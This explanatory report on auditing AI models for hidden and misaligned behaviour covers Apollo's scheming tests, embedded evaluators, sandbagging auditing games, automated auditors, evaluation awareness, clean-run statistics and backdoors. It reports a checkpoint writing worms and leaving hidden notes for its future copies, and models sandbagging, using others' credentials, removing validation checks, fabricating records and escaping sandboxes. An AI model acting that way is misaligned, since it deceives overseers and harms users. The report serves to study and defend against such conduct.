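In 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 to test for scheming. Apollo placed the model in situations where deceiving people would help it achieve a goal. The checkpoint schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. In some tests it tried to write a self-spreading computer worm, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

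In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic attributed most of these results to the checkpoint's willingness to follow harmful system prompts, a problem it had not yet tried to fix. The company also found that it had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to prevent this. After further training, Anthropic saw far less of the behaviour in its own tests of similar situations, and released the model. It did not repeat Apollo's exact tests on a later checkpoint.

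Apollo's findings were therefore a poor estimate of how the released model would behave, although they may have been accurate about the checkpoint. They were still valuable because they showed what Anthropic's training process could produce when one part of it went wrong. An auditor of a later Claude model would have good reason to ask whether the company had included all the intended datasets.

It is hard to say how much the model improved when the auditor's test isn't repeated. Suppose the coding agent's checkpoint 25 takes unauthorised destructive actions on 40 in 1,000 of an outside auditor's tasks. The company changes the training, and checkpoint 40 takes such actions on 1 in 1,000 of the company's own tasks. The agent may have become much safer, or the company's tasks may be easier. Running both checkpoints on both sets of tasks would separate the two explanations, if the company had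 saved checkpoint 25 and the auditor was willing to share its tasks or run them again.

A good result can go out of date just as quickly. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and weeks later it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Outside auditors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often tested only models that were nearly ready for release. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

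In October, Anthropic started giving METR much more access. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction but may not reveal what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

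Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company uses this arrangement because some safety evidence could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions, but the public has to rely largely on their judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme, but it illustrates the problem. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

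OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes its terms at length, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the four projects:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of attempts, monitoring records | Its first assessment covers only this run |
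| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, some staff | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The tests and their results, selected models, safety case documents | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
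| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's project comes closest to an audit of training as it happens. At several points in the run, METR can compare what the monitors flagged with what the model did, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can also set its own priorities within the run. Finding that the monitors had missed a common kind of misconduct would cast doubt on the flag counts OpenAI uses to manage training.

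Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and many safety researchers do not think these terms provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

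Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism does not depend on its motives. However, OpenAI cannot demand redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how any redaction or refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz considers the four projects worthwhile but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could find a run's flag rate alarming without learning whether OpenAI had broken its own rules by continuing the run.

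Even generous access is of limited use if auditors don't have enough time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR may well face the same difficulty with OpenAI's largest training run.

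## Searching a checkpoint for hidden behaviour

Tests on a training schedule mostly measure problems that the developer has already thought of. A **hidden behaviour** does not show up in ordinary tests, but some inputs bring it out. Suppose the coding agent almost never deletes anything without permission, but sometimes wipes a database and builds a new one after failing twice to restructure it. If only a few of the company's 5,000 test tasks involve such repeated failures, the agent's measured rate of unauthorised deletions can stay below 1 in 1,000, yet the agent can still do great damage to a customer who restructures databases every week. More ordinary test tasks would do little to expose the problem, so an auditor has to look for the **trigger input**, the input that brings the behaviour out.

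### From a suspicion to a cause

The search starts with a hypothesis. An auditor might notice that every database in the agent's reinforcement learning tasks was a copy that the training system restored after each attempt. The agent could have learned that wiping a database is harmless.

The auditor then varies the scenario, preferably one feature at a time. Suppose the agent wipes the database in none of 200 runs after one failed attempt, and in 9 of 200 after two. The auditor next reads the transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote and did. These may show that the grader miscounted, or that the agent mistook the database for a test copy. An agent that confuses real data with test data needs a different fix from one that knows the data is real and deletes it anyway.

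If the company shares its training records, the auditor can check how the agent was rewarded when it wiped a database during training. If most of those attempts received the maximum reward, the hypothesis that the rewards caused the behaviour would be more plausible, but not proven.

With white-box access, the auditor can also train a **probe**, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the network's internal activity. The probe might show that the agent represents the database as disposable just before wiping it. To test whether this pattern of activity affects the behaviour, the auditor suppresses it and repeats the 200 runs. If the count falls from 9 to 1, and a random change of the same size leaves it near 9, the pattern probably contributes to the behaviour.

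Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026) proposes a research agenda for automating much of this work, but does not present a working tool. An expert would ask about a model's behaviour, and an AI agent would turn the question into a hypothesis about the internals, find the responsible components, change them and check for side effects. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets out eight requirements for such audits and concludes that current methods fail two of them. They cannot automatically locate the relevant mechanisms in large models, and they cannot faithfully translate a mechanism into an expert's terms with an estimate of how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Without that estimate, an auditor who finds one reason why the agent wipes databases cannot tell whether there are others.

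An auditor needs only black-box access to vary scenarios and read transcripts. Training records mainly help the auditor decide where to look, and white-box access lets the auditor test an explanation. Experiments only partly support the expected result, that auditors with more access find more hidden behaviours.

### Games with a known answer

When an audit of a real model finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. An **auditing game** avoids this problem by having one team train a known flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, look for it.

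In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored it, and then trained it to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams found the objective. The result is encouraging, but the exercise included no harmless models designed to mislead the auditors, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

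The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, included such decoys in a game about **sandbagging**, in which a model conceals what it can do. Sandbagging would undermine any inability argument or warning threshold that relies on test scores. In the game, one team prepared five models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two performed below their true ability on some tests, and the other three were harmless, though some had odd habits. An auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes.

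The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They considered each harmless model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the one model they recommended for deployment was a sandbagger. A probe had correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the auditors did not rely on it much because it also reacted to harmless quirks and they had no good way to check it.

They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. When they trained the sandbagger they had missed on a single correct example of a test task, its score rose sharply. They also cleared one harmless model, but became less suspicious of the sandbagger they had caught earlier, so their final result was two out of five. They had not had time to train the earlier sandbagger on the task where it was underperforming, which later analysis suggests would have exposed it.

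Training on a correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model in the game. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to a developer that only wants to know what its model can do, because it can use the score after training, but the method is less helpful to an auditor checking for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also warn that sandbagging may be harder to remove when it arises from a model's own goals. They add that one auditing team and ten models, five of them from a trial game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

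*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier test at Anthropic, using models that sabotaged the company's internal work but had not been trained to hide it. An automated auditor called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to assess three saboteurs and two harmless models. He identified all five correctly.

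Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Petri had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this did not stand out in the averages because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An auditor of the coding agent should do the same, since nine wiped databases would hardly change an average over thousands of runs.

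People can play a particular auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hard-coding expected test results instead of solving the coding problem. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which gave 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. The investigator, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each model and then had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

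| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the investigator's tool had fixed | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

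The three best tools needed access only to the model's inputs and outputs, though an auditor could not use them through an ordinary chat window. They worked well because a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. The investigator often failed to understand good evidence, so these results do not show that white-box access is useless. In a model that hard-coded test results, one tool picked out internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator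 might have made better use of the clue.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Composer's broken tool calls, described earlier, arose unplanned during training. Success in auditing games may not carry over to flaws like these. A planted flaw usually comes from a short period of fine-tuning on a narrow topic, which can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity, while a flaw that develops over months of training may be more diffuse. The investigator in *AuditBench* also knew that every model had a planted behaviour and had ten guesses at what it was. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is a flaw, and a company could hardly act on a report that listed ten possible flaws, at most one of them real.

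Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The sandbagging models in the British game had learned to underperform directly, so they did not need to plan it in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have noticed. A model that began sandbagging without being trained to might reveal its plan in that reasoning. But it might also adapt if it detected an auditor's methods, which would make it harder to catch.

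In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the training method alone had a large effect on how often the investigator succeeded. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future frontier model, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often an auditor would find a flaw that arose naturally. A developer could get somewhat better evidence by giving new auditors one of its own old checkpoints, whose flaws were discovered later, and seeing whether they find them.

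### Automated auditors

The range of possible situations is too large for people to explore by hand, so developers increasingly use AI agents to search it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents. One held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Another wrote new evaluations, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to.

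Petri, which Anthropic released later that year, expands short instructions, each describing a situation to explore, into multi-turn conversations with the target model and scores the results. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, tests of 14 frontier models with 111 such instructions brought out deception, cooperation with human misuse and attempts to subvert oversight. Anthropic has used auditing agents of this kind for the system cards of its Claude models.

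The starting instructions limit what Petri is likely to find. Its standard set mostly concerns high-stakes sabotage, which helps explain its poor overall result in *AuditBench*. Petri's summaries still helped the investigator identify a behaviour that shows up over several turns, giving in to users who are wrong. The investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it also relied too much on the summaries and explored less on its own, so it missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. A company auditing the coding agent should therefore write its own instructions, based on the hazards in its safety case, and have some auditors work without seeing the others' results.

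OpenAI gives its auditor agents considerable computing power and lets them change the task and its surroundings, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. An auditor testing the coding agent might make a database restructuring fail once, see the agent ask for help, and then make it fail again when nobody is available to answer. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. They also found a model fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI uses the same scenarios to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain this behaviour.

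OpenAI has not published rates for these findings, and rates from an adversarial search would be hard to interpret. An auditor that keeps adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often customers would see it. To estimate that, the company needs a large enough and representative sample of tasks.

When OpenAI confirms a finding that its existing tests did not cover, it turns the finding into a fixed test so that it can compare models and check whether a fix has worked. The coding company could write 300 tasks in which a restructuring fails twice, vary the databases and users, and run the tasks on every later checkpoint.

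Real incidents can also supply tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. The model had been worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer. OpenAI found that improvement on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, which is good evidence that such tests can be useful beyond the incidents behind them. But if the agent is trained on all 300 database tasks, a perfect score may only mean that it has learned those tasks, so it would be wise to keep some of them out of training.

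### When the model recognises a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It affects nearly every method in this section, because a scenario invented by an auditor is a test. Researchers measure it in several ways, each with a different weakness.

Auditors can ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models classified 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Models also tended to label real use as a test. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted.

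Researchers can instead read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning of the company's o3 model. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Reasoning about scoring and oversight more generally, which OpenAI calls metagaming, also increased in capability tests. A simple keyword search would have missed some of it, because the model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it.

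A model may also recognise a test without writing it down. In one scenario where o3 could falsify logs, the share of attempts with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of capability training and release, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to mention the scoring.

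Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal some awareness of being tested that the model does not put in writing. Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts from its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigator found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company reported little about how the model's behaviour changed. This is a serious omission, because readers cannot tell from the 43% figure alone whether the audit made the model look too safe or too dangerous.

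OpenAI's finding about warnings, mentioned earlier, conflicts with the usual worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

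The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When a model guessed instead that the test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attack has a reason to ignore it.

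Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling them it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, though the study covered only six models from one company and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. The auditor of the coding agent could run the same database tasks while stating the correct purpose, a wrong purpose or none. If the rate of destructive actions hardly changes, the model's guesses about the test probably matter little on those tasks. If it changes a lot, the original rate is a poor guide to how the agent behaves with customers.

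Evaluation awareness has already limited outside audits. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and gave the model's strong awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment (Ivanov, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz expects future versions to be aware of tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

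Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations from real use and has a new model continue them. For coding tasks, a separate model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the repository and records of the original session. But one inconsistent response can show the model that the setting is artificial, and a simulation that fools one generation of models may not fool the next. Anthropic also builds scenarios from real internal transcripts, but according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A safety case therefore shouldn't depend on behavioural tests alone, however realistic they look to people.

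### Passing the test with a fragile interior

A model can also pass behavioural tests without recognising them as tests, because they do not measure how close it is to behaving badly. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They altered three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B) so that each still refused harmful requests but became much easier to push into complying.

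Ordinary tests did not expose the alteration. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and standard jailbreak prompts showed no consistent difference between them. A fixed probe of internal activity could not distinguish the versions either, so white-box access was not enough by itself, and the auditor had to change something inside the model and observe the effect.

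The altered and original versions of each model behaved very differently when the researchers made a small, targeted change to the activations in one middle layer. The altered Gemma complied with 54% of harmful requests and the original with 3%. For Llama the figures were 86% and 9%, and for Qwen 82% and 48%. The Qwen comparison is less clear because the original also complied often.

The researchers used the original models as one control, because a method that broke every model equally would have revealed nothing about the alteration. They also applied random changes of matched size, which produced harmful answers to at most 12% of requests, so the weakness was specific to certain directions of change. They also included an openly harmful version of each model for comparison.

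Harmful fine-tuning also took effect sooner in the altered models. They reached 80% compliance at the first check, after five training steps, while the originals took between 10 and 25 steps on average. The difference remained when the researchers used harmful examples from a source not used to create the altered models.

Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces similar ones. They ran the same audit on four released models with safety training and found no large weakness of this kind, although Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16 of 60 requests after a targeted push and 8 of 60 after a random one. For now, the experiment shows that this kind of fragility is possible and that common tests can miss it.

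How much a fragile refusal matters depends on who can change the model. A customer who only sends tasks to the coding agent cannot alter its internal activity, but one who can fine-tune it might turn the refusal into a destructive action much more quickly than the original test results suggest.

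## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the coding agent completes 3,000 test tasks without an unauthorised destructive action. If the tasks resemble real work and the graders are reliable, the company can easily calculate how high the true rate of such actions could still be. But a hidden behaviour can make those assumptions false without changing the test results.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

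If the agent fails on a share p of tasks, the chance that it gets through one task without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance for n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean tasks is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. After 3,000 clean tasks, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

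For other rates, the company solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n. When p is small, n is very close to ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300,000 clean tasks. For 99% confidence, the company needs about 4,600 clean tasks for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 460,000 for 1 in 100,000.

The company can also allow some failures if it runs more tasks:

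| Failures allowed | Tasks for 1 in 1,000 | Tasks for 1 in 100,000 | Chance that an agent with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 475,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 775,000 | 46% |

An agent twice as good as it needs to be would still fail each of these tests more often than not. This may tempt the company to keep testing until the numbers look better, which would invalidate the 95%, because that figure holds only if the company chooses a row before it starts. Picking the best of several checkpoints also invalidates it. If 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will have a clean run of 3,000 tasks.

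If the company finds a failure and retrains the agent, the count restarts at zero because the earlier tasks were run on the old weights. Some theorists are looking for bounds that also cover later updates, but this calculation doesn't provide one.

It also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tasks come from 100 repositories, 30 from each, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the repository. The company then has only 100 independent observations, which support a limit of about 3 in 100.

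The tasks also have to be a random sample of what customers ask for. Otherwise, the company is estimating the failure rate for a different mix of tasks. The graders also have to notice the failures. If they miss half of the destructive actions, the company needs 6,000 apparently clean tasks to support the same claim.

### Very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose failure could crash an aircraft. A common target for such software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the calculation above, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340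 years.

Redundancy does not solve this problem. If an agent and a separate monitor each fail on 1 in 1,000 tasks, they fail together on 1 in a million only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cited experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Two language models trained on similar data could easily fail on the same tasks too. To find out how often both fail, the company would have to measure a very low rate, which was the original problem.

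*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines what a clean record implies about future failures. Suppose the company initially treats every possible failure rate for the agent as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tasks, the next 3,000 have about an even chance of all being clean. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, the chance that none goes wrong is 0.3%.

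A company can be more optimistic if it has other grounds for confidence, such as a careful design process or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that such evidence, even combined with test results, could not show that a system meets targets as strict as those in aviation.

This argument matters much less for the coding agent's claim of 1 in 1,000. The company may even be able to run 300,000 tasks, since it can run many copies of the agent at once, though writing that many distinct, realistic tasks would be hard. But no amount of testing could directly support a limit like the 1 in 10 million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sample case. For claims like that, a developer needs evidence other than a failure count. Some researchers try to estimate how often a model would produce a rare output without waiting for it to appear in a sample.

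### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

A clean test result can also mislead when the dangerous situation is rarer in the tests than in real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how large the resulting error can be for a dangerous model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless the input contains a trigger. ε is the share of test inputs that contain a trigger, δ is the share of real inputs that do, and L is the difference in average harm between inputs with a trigger and those without.

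Suppose a version of the coding agent wipes the database every time a restructuring fails twice, and never otherwise, so L is 1. This situation occurs in 1 in 10,000 test tasks but in 1 in 50 tasks from one group of customers. The failure rate for these customers is 2%, which is 20 times the company's limit. Yet there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random test tasks won't include the situation.

Srivastava proves that if an auditor samples m test tasks at random, the expected error in the estimated failure rate is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m in the worst case. Here that is (0.02/4) × 0.74, or about 0.37 percentage points, which is nearly four times the rate the company wants to verify. The proof compares the dangerous agent with a safe one. If no trigger appears, the two produce identical results, so the auditor has to give both the same estimate, although the safe agent's failure rate is 0 and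 the dangerous agent's is 2%. With 30,000 tasks the bound falls to 0.025 percentage points, because the auditor would probably see a trigger.

The auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε tasks to have a probability of 1 − η of seeing at least one trigger. In this example, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tasks. The calculation is the same as for a clean run, with the trigger in place of the failure. But seeing one trigger is sure to reveal the misbehavior only if the agent always misbehaves on it. In the earlier database experiment, the agent wiped the database in 9 of 200 runs after two failures. At that rate, the auditor would need about 666,000 random tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wipe.

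An auditor can also choose each task after seeing the previous results. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, because every new task has the same chance ε of hitting one. After m tasks, the worst-case expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the auditor runs 1,000 tasks, this lower bound is about L/44,000.

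That error is far too small to matter for the coding agent. Randomly scattered triggers are on average as rare in customers' tasks as in tests, so an agent with this flaw would normally meet the company's limit. The adaptive bound is mainly a problem for claims about very rare catastrophes.

Real flaws are also more likely to follow a pattern that an auditor can guess. For example, an auditor who suspects that repeated database failures are dangerous might write 150 tasks that include them. If the agent passes all 150, its failure rate in this situation is below 2% with 95% confidence. Since the situation makes up 2% of these customers' tasks, it adds less than 0.4 failures per 1,000 tasks to the overall failure rate. An auditor learns far more about this flaw from these 150 tasks than from thousands of random ones, but learns nothing from them about triggers the auditor hasn't thought of.

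### What a probe adds

Srivastava's white-box result concerns an auditor with a probe that detects trigger inputs. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. This value is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses at random. According to the result, 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) samples from deployment and as many from the tests are enough to estimate the failure rate in deployment to within r, with probability 1 − η.

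If the probe flags 90% of triggers and clears 95% of other inputs, γ is 0.85. The auditor then needs about 1.4 million samples of each kind to get an estimate that is within one percentage point with 95% probability. Getting within 0.1 percentage points, the scale of the company's claim, would take about 137 million. If the probe flags only 30% of triggers, even the one-point estimate takes about 16 million.

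The derivation of this sample size also contains a mistake. Srivastava uses a formula to correct the estimated harm for the probe's errors. If the probe is imperfect, the formula can work only when half of all inputs are triggers. With 2% triggers, as in the database example, it gives a 30% chance of a wipe on a trigger input, when the true chance is 100%. More samples would not fix this, so the sample size is unproven.

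An auditor who can score the agent's actions on samples from deployment doesn't need the probe. Counting failures directly in about 18,000 samples gives an estimate of the failure rate within one percentage point. A probe is more useful when the auditor can monitor the agent's internal activity during customers' tasks but can't tell whether each task ended well. It could also help the auditor find suspicious cases to read, which requires much less precision than estimating a rate.

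### Do real models behave like this?

Srivastava's bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava does not claim that typical models have such flaws. The strongest assumption is that the dangerous model looks perfectly safe on every input without a trigger. But a coding agent that has learned to treat databases as disposable would probably be careless with backups and log files too, and an auditor might notice this in ordinary tests and investigate.

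A mismatch between test conditions and real use is a more realistic problem than a system designed to behave differently in tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow. A customer in a snowy region would drive in snow on almost every trip.

Evaluation awareness could create an even larger gap. If a model recognised every test and misbehaved only in real use, ε would be 0 and δ would be 1, and adding test tasks would not reduce the error. But current models don't fit this extreme case very well. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the test than in real use, so a clean result would, if anything, have understated their performance in real use.

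The bounds are therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent. They are more useful for showing which claims need evidence beyond random testing. A clean run does little to support the company's claim if the company cannot show that its test tasks include the situations its customers often face.

### Test tasks that the model has already seen

In the cases so far, the agent had not seen the test tasks before. But suppose the company publishes its 3,000 tasks and later trains a new checkpoint on text that includes them. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can conclude if the developer may have trained on every test item. In the basic version of the problem, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs on those items.

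The central negative result compares two agents that both behave perfectly on the 3,000 published tasks. On all other tasks, one is safe and the other is destructive. If 95% of customers' tasks differ from every published task, the two agents' failure rates differ by 95 percentage points. Because their test results are identical, any estimate based on those results is the same for both agents, and it will be wrong by at least 47.5 points for one of them.

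The evaluator can avoid this problem only if a small number of cases make up most real inputs, so that the test items cover nearly everything people ask. In Talwar's example of a transit agency's chatbot, many passengers will ask how much a monthly pass costs, so the chatbot's answer to that question matters even if it appeared in the training data. Word use is also concentrated. In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the 10,000 most common ones made up nearly 93% of the text, so an evaluator could test a text-to-speech system reasonably well on a fixed list of words.

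An evaluator needs many more samples when the developer may have already used the test items. The number grows roughly with k/α², where k is the number of common inputs and α is the acceptable error, compared with 1/α² for fresh items. With 1,000 common inputs, the evaluator may need on the order of 1,000 times as many samples. In the worst case, a model can make its mistakes on exactly those inputs that are more common in real use than in the sample.

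The coding agent's tasks are not concentrated in this sense. Customers often ask for the same kinds of bug fix, but each has a different repository, so the exact input almost never repeats. Grouping similar tasks would help only if the agent behaved the same way on every task in a group. An auditor can at least use Talwar's method to estimate from samples how concentrated the inputs are. The method also gives a valid range for the failure rate on any set of inputs, but the range is too wide to be useful when the inputs rarely repeat.

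Fresh tasks solve the problem, and they may be easier to get for the coding agent than for many other systems. Talwar notes that correct answers for new test items can be hard to obtain, but a grader doesn't need a model solution to see whether the agent deleted a database. After the company has fixed the training data, it could draw new tasks from customers' jobs, use them once for the audit, and retire them.

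Talwar's negative result, like Srivastava's, allows for the worst possible developer, but ordinary training on leaked tasks is unlikely to produce an agent that is safe only on those tasks. Talwar cites research on image models in which scores fell on new images but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A stable ranking does not support the company's claim, which is about an absolute rate.

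### Undetectable backdoors

Accidental flaws often leave clues, but someone who plants a flaw can use cryptography to hide it. A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that its creator can trigger with a secret change to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the contractor can tell any applicant how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

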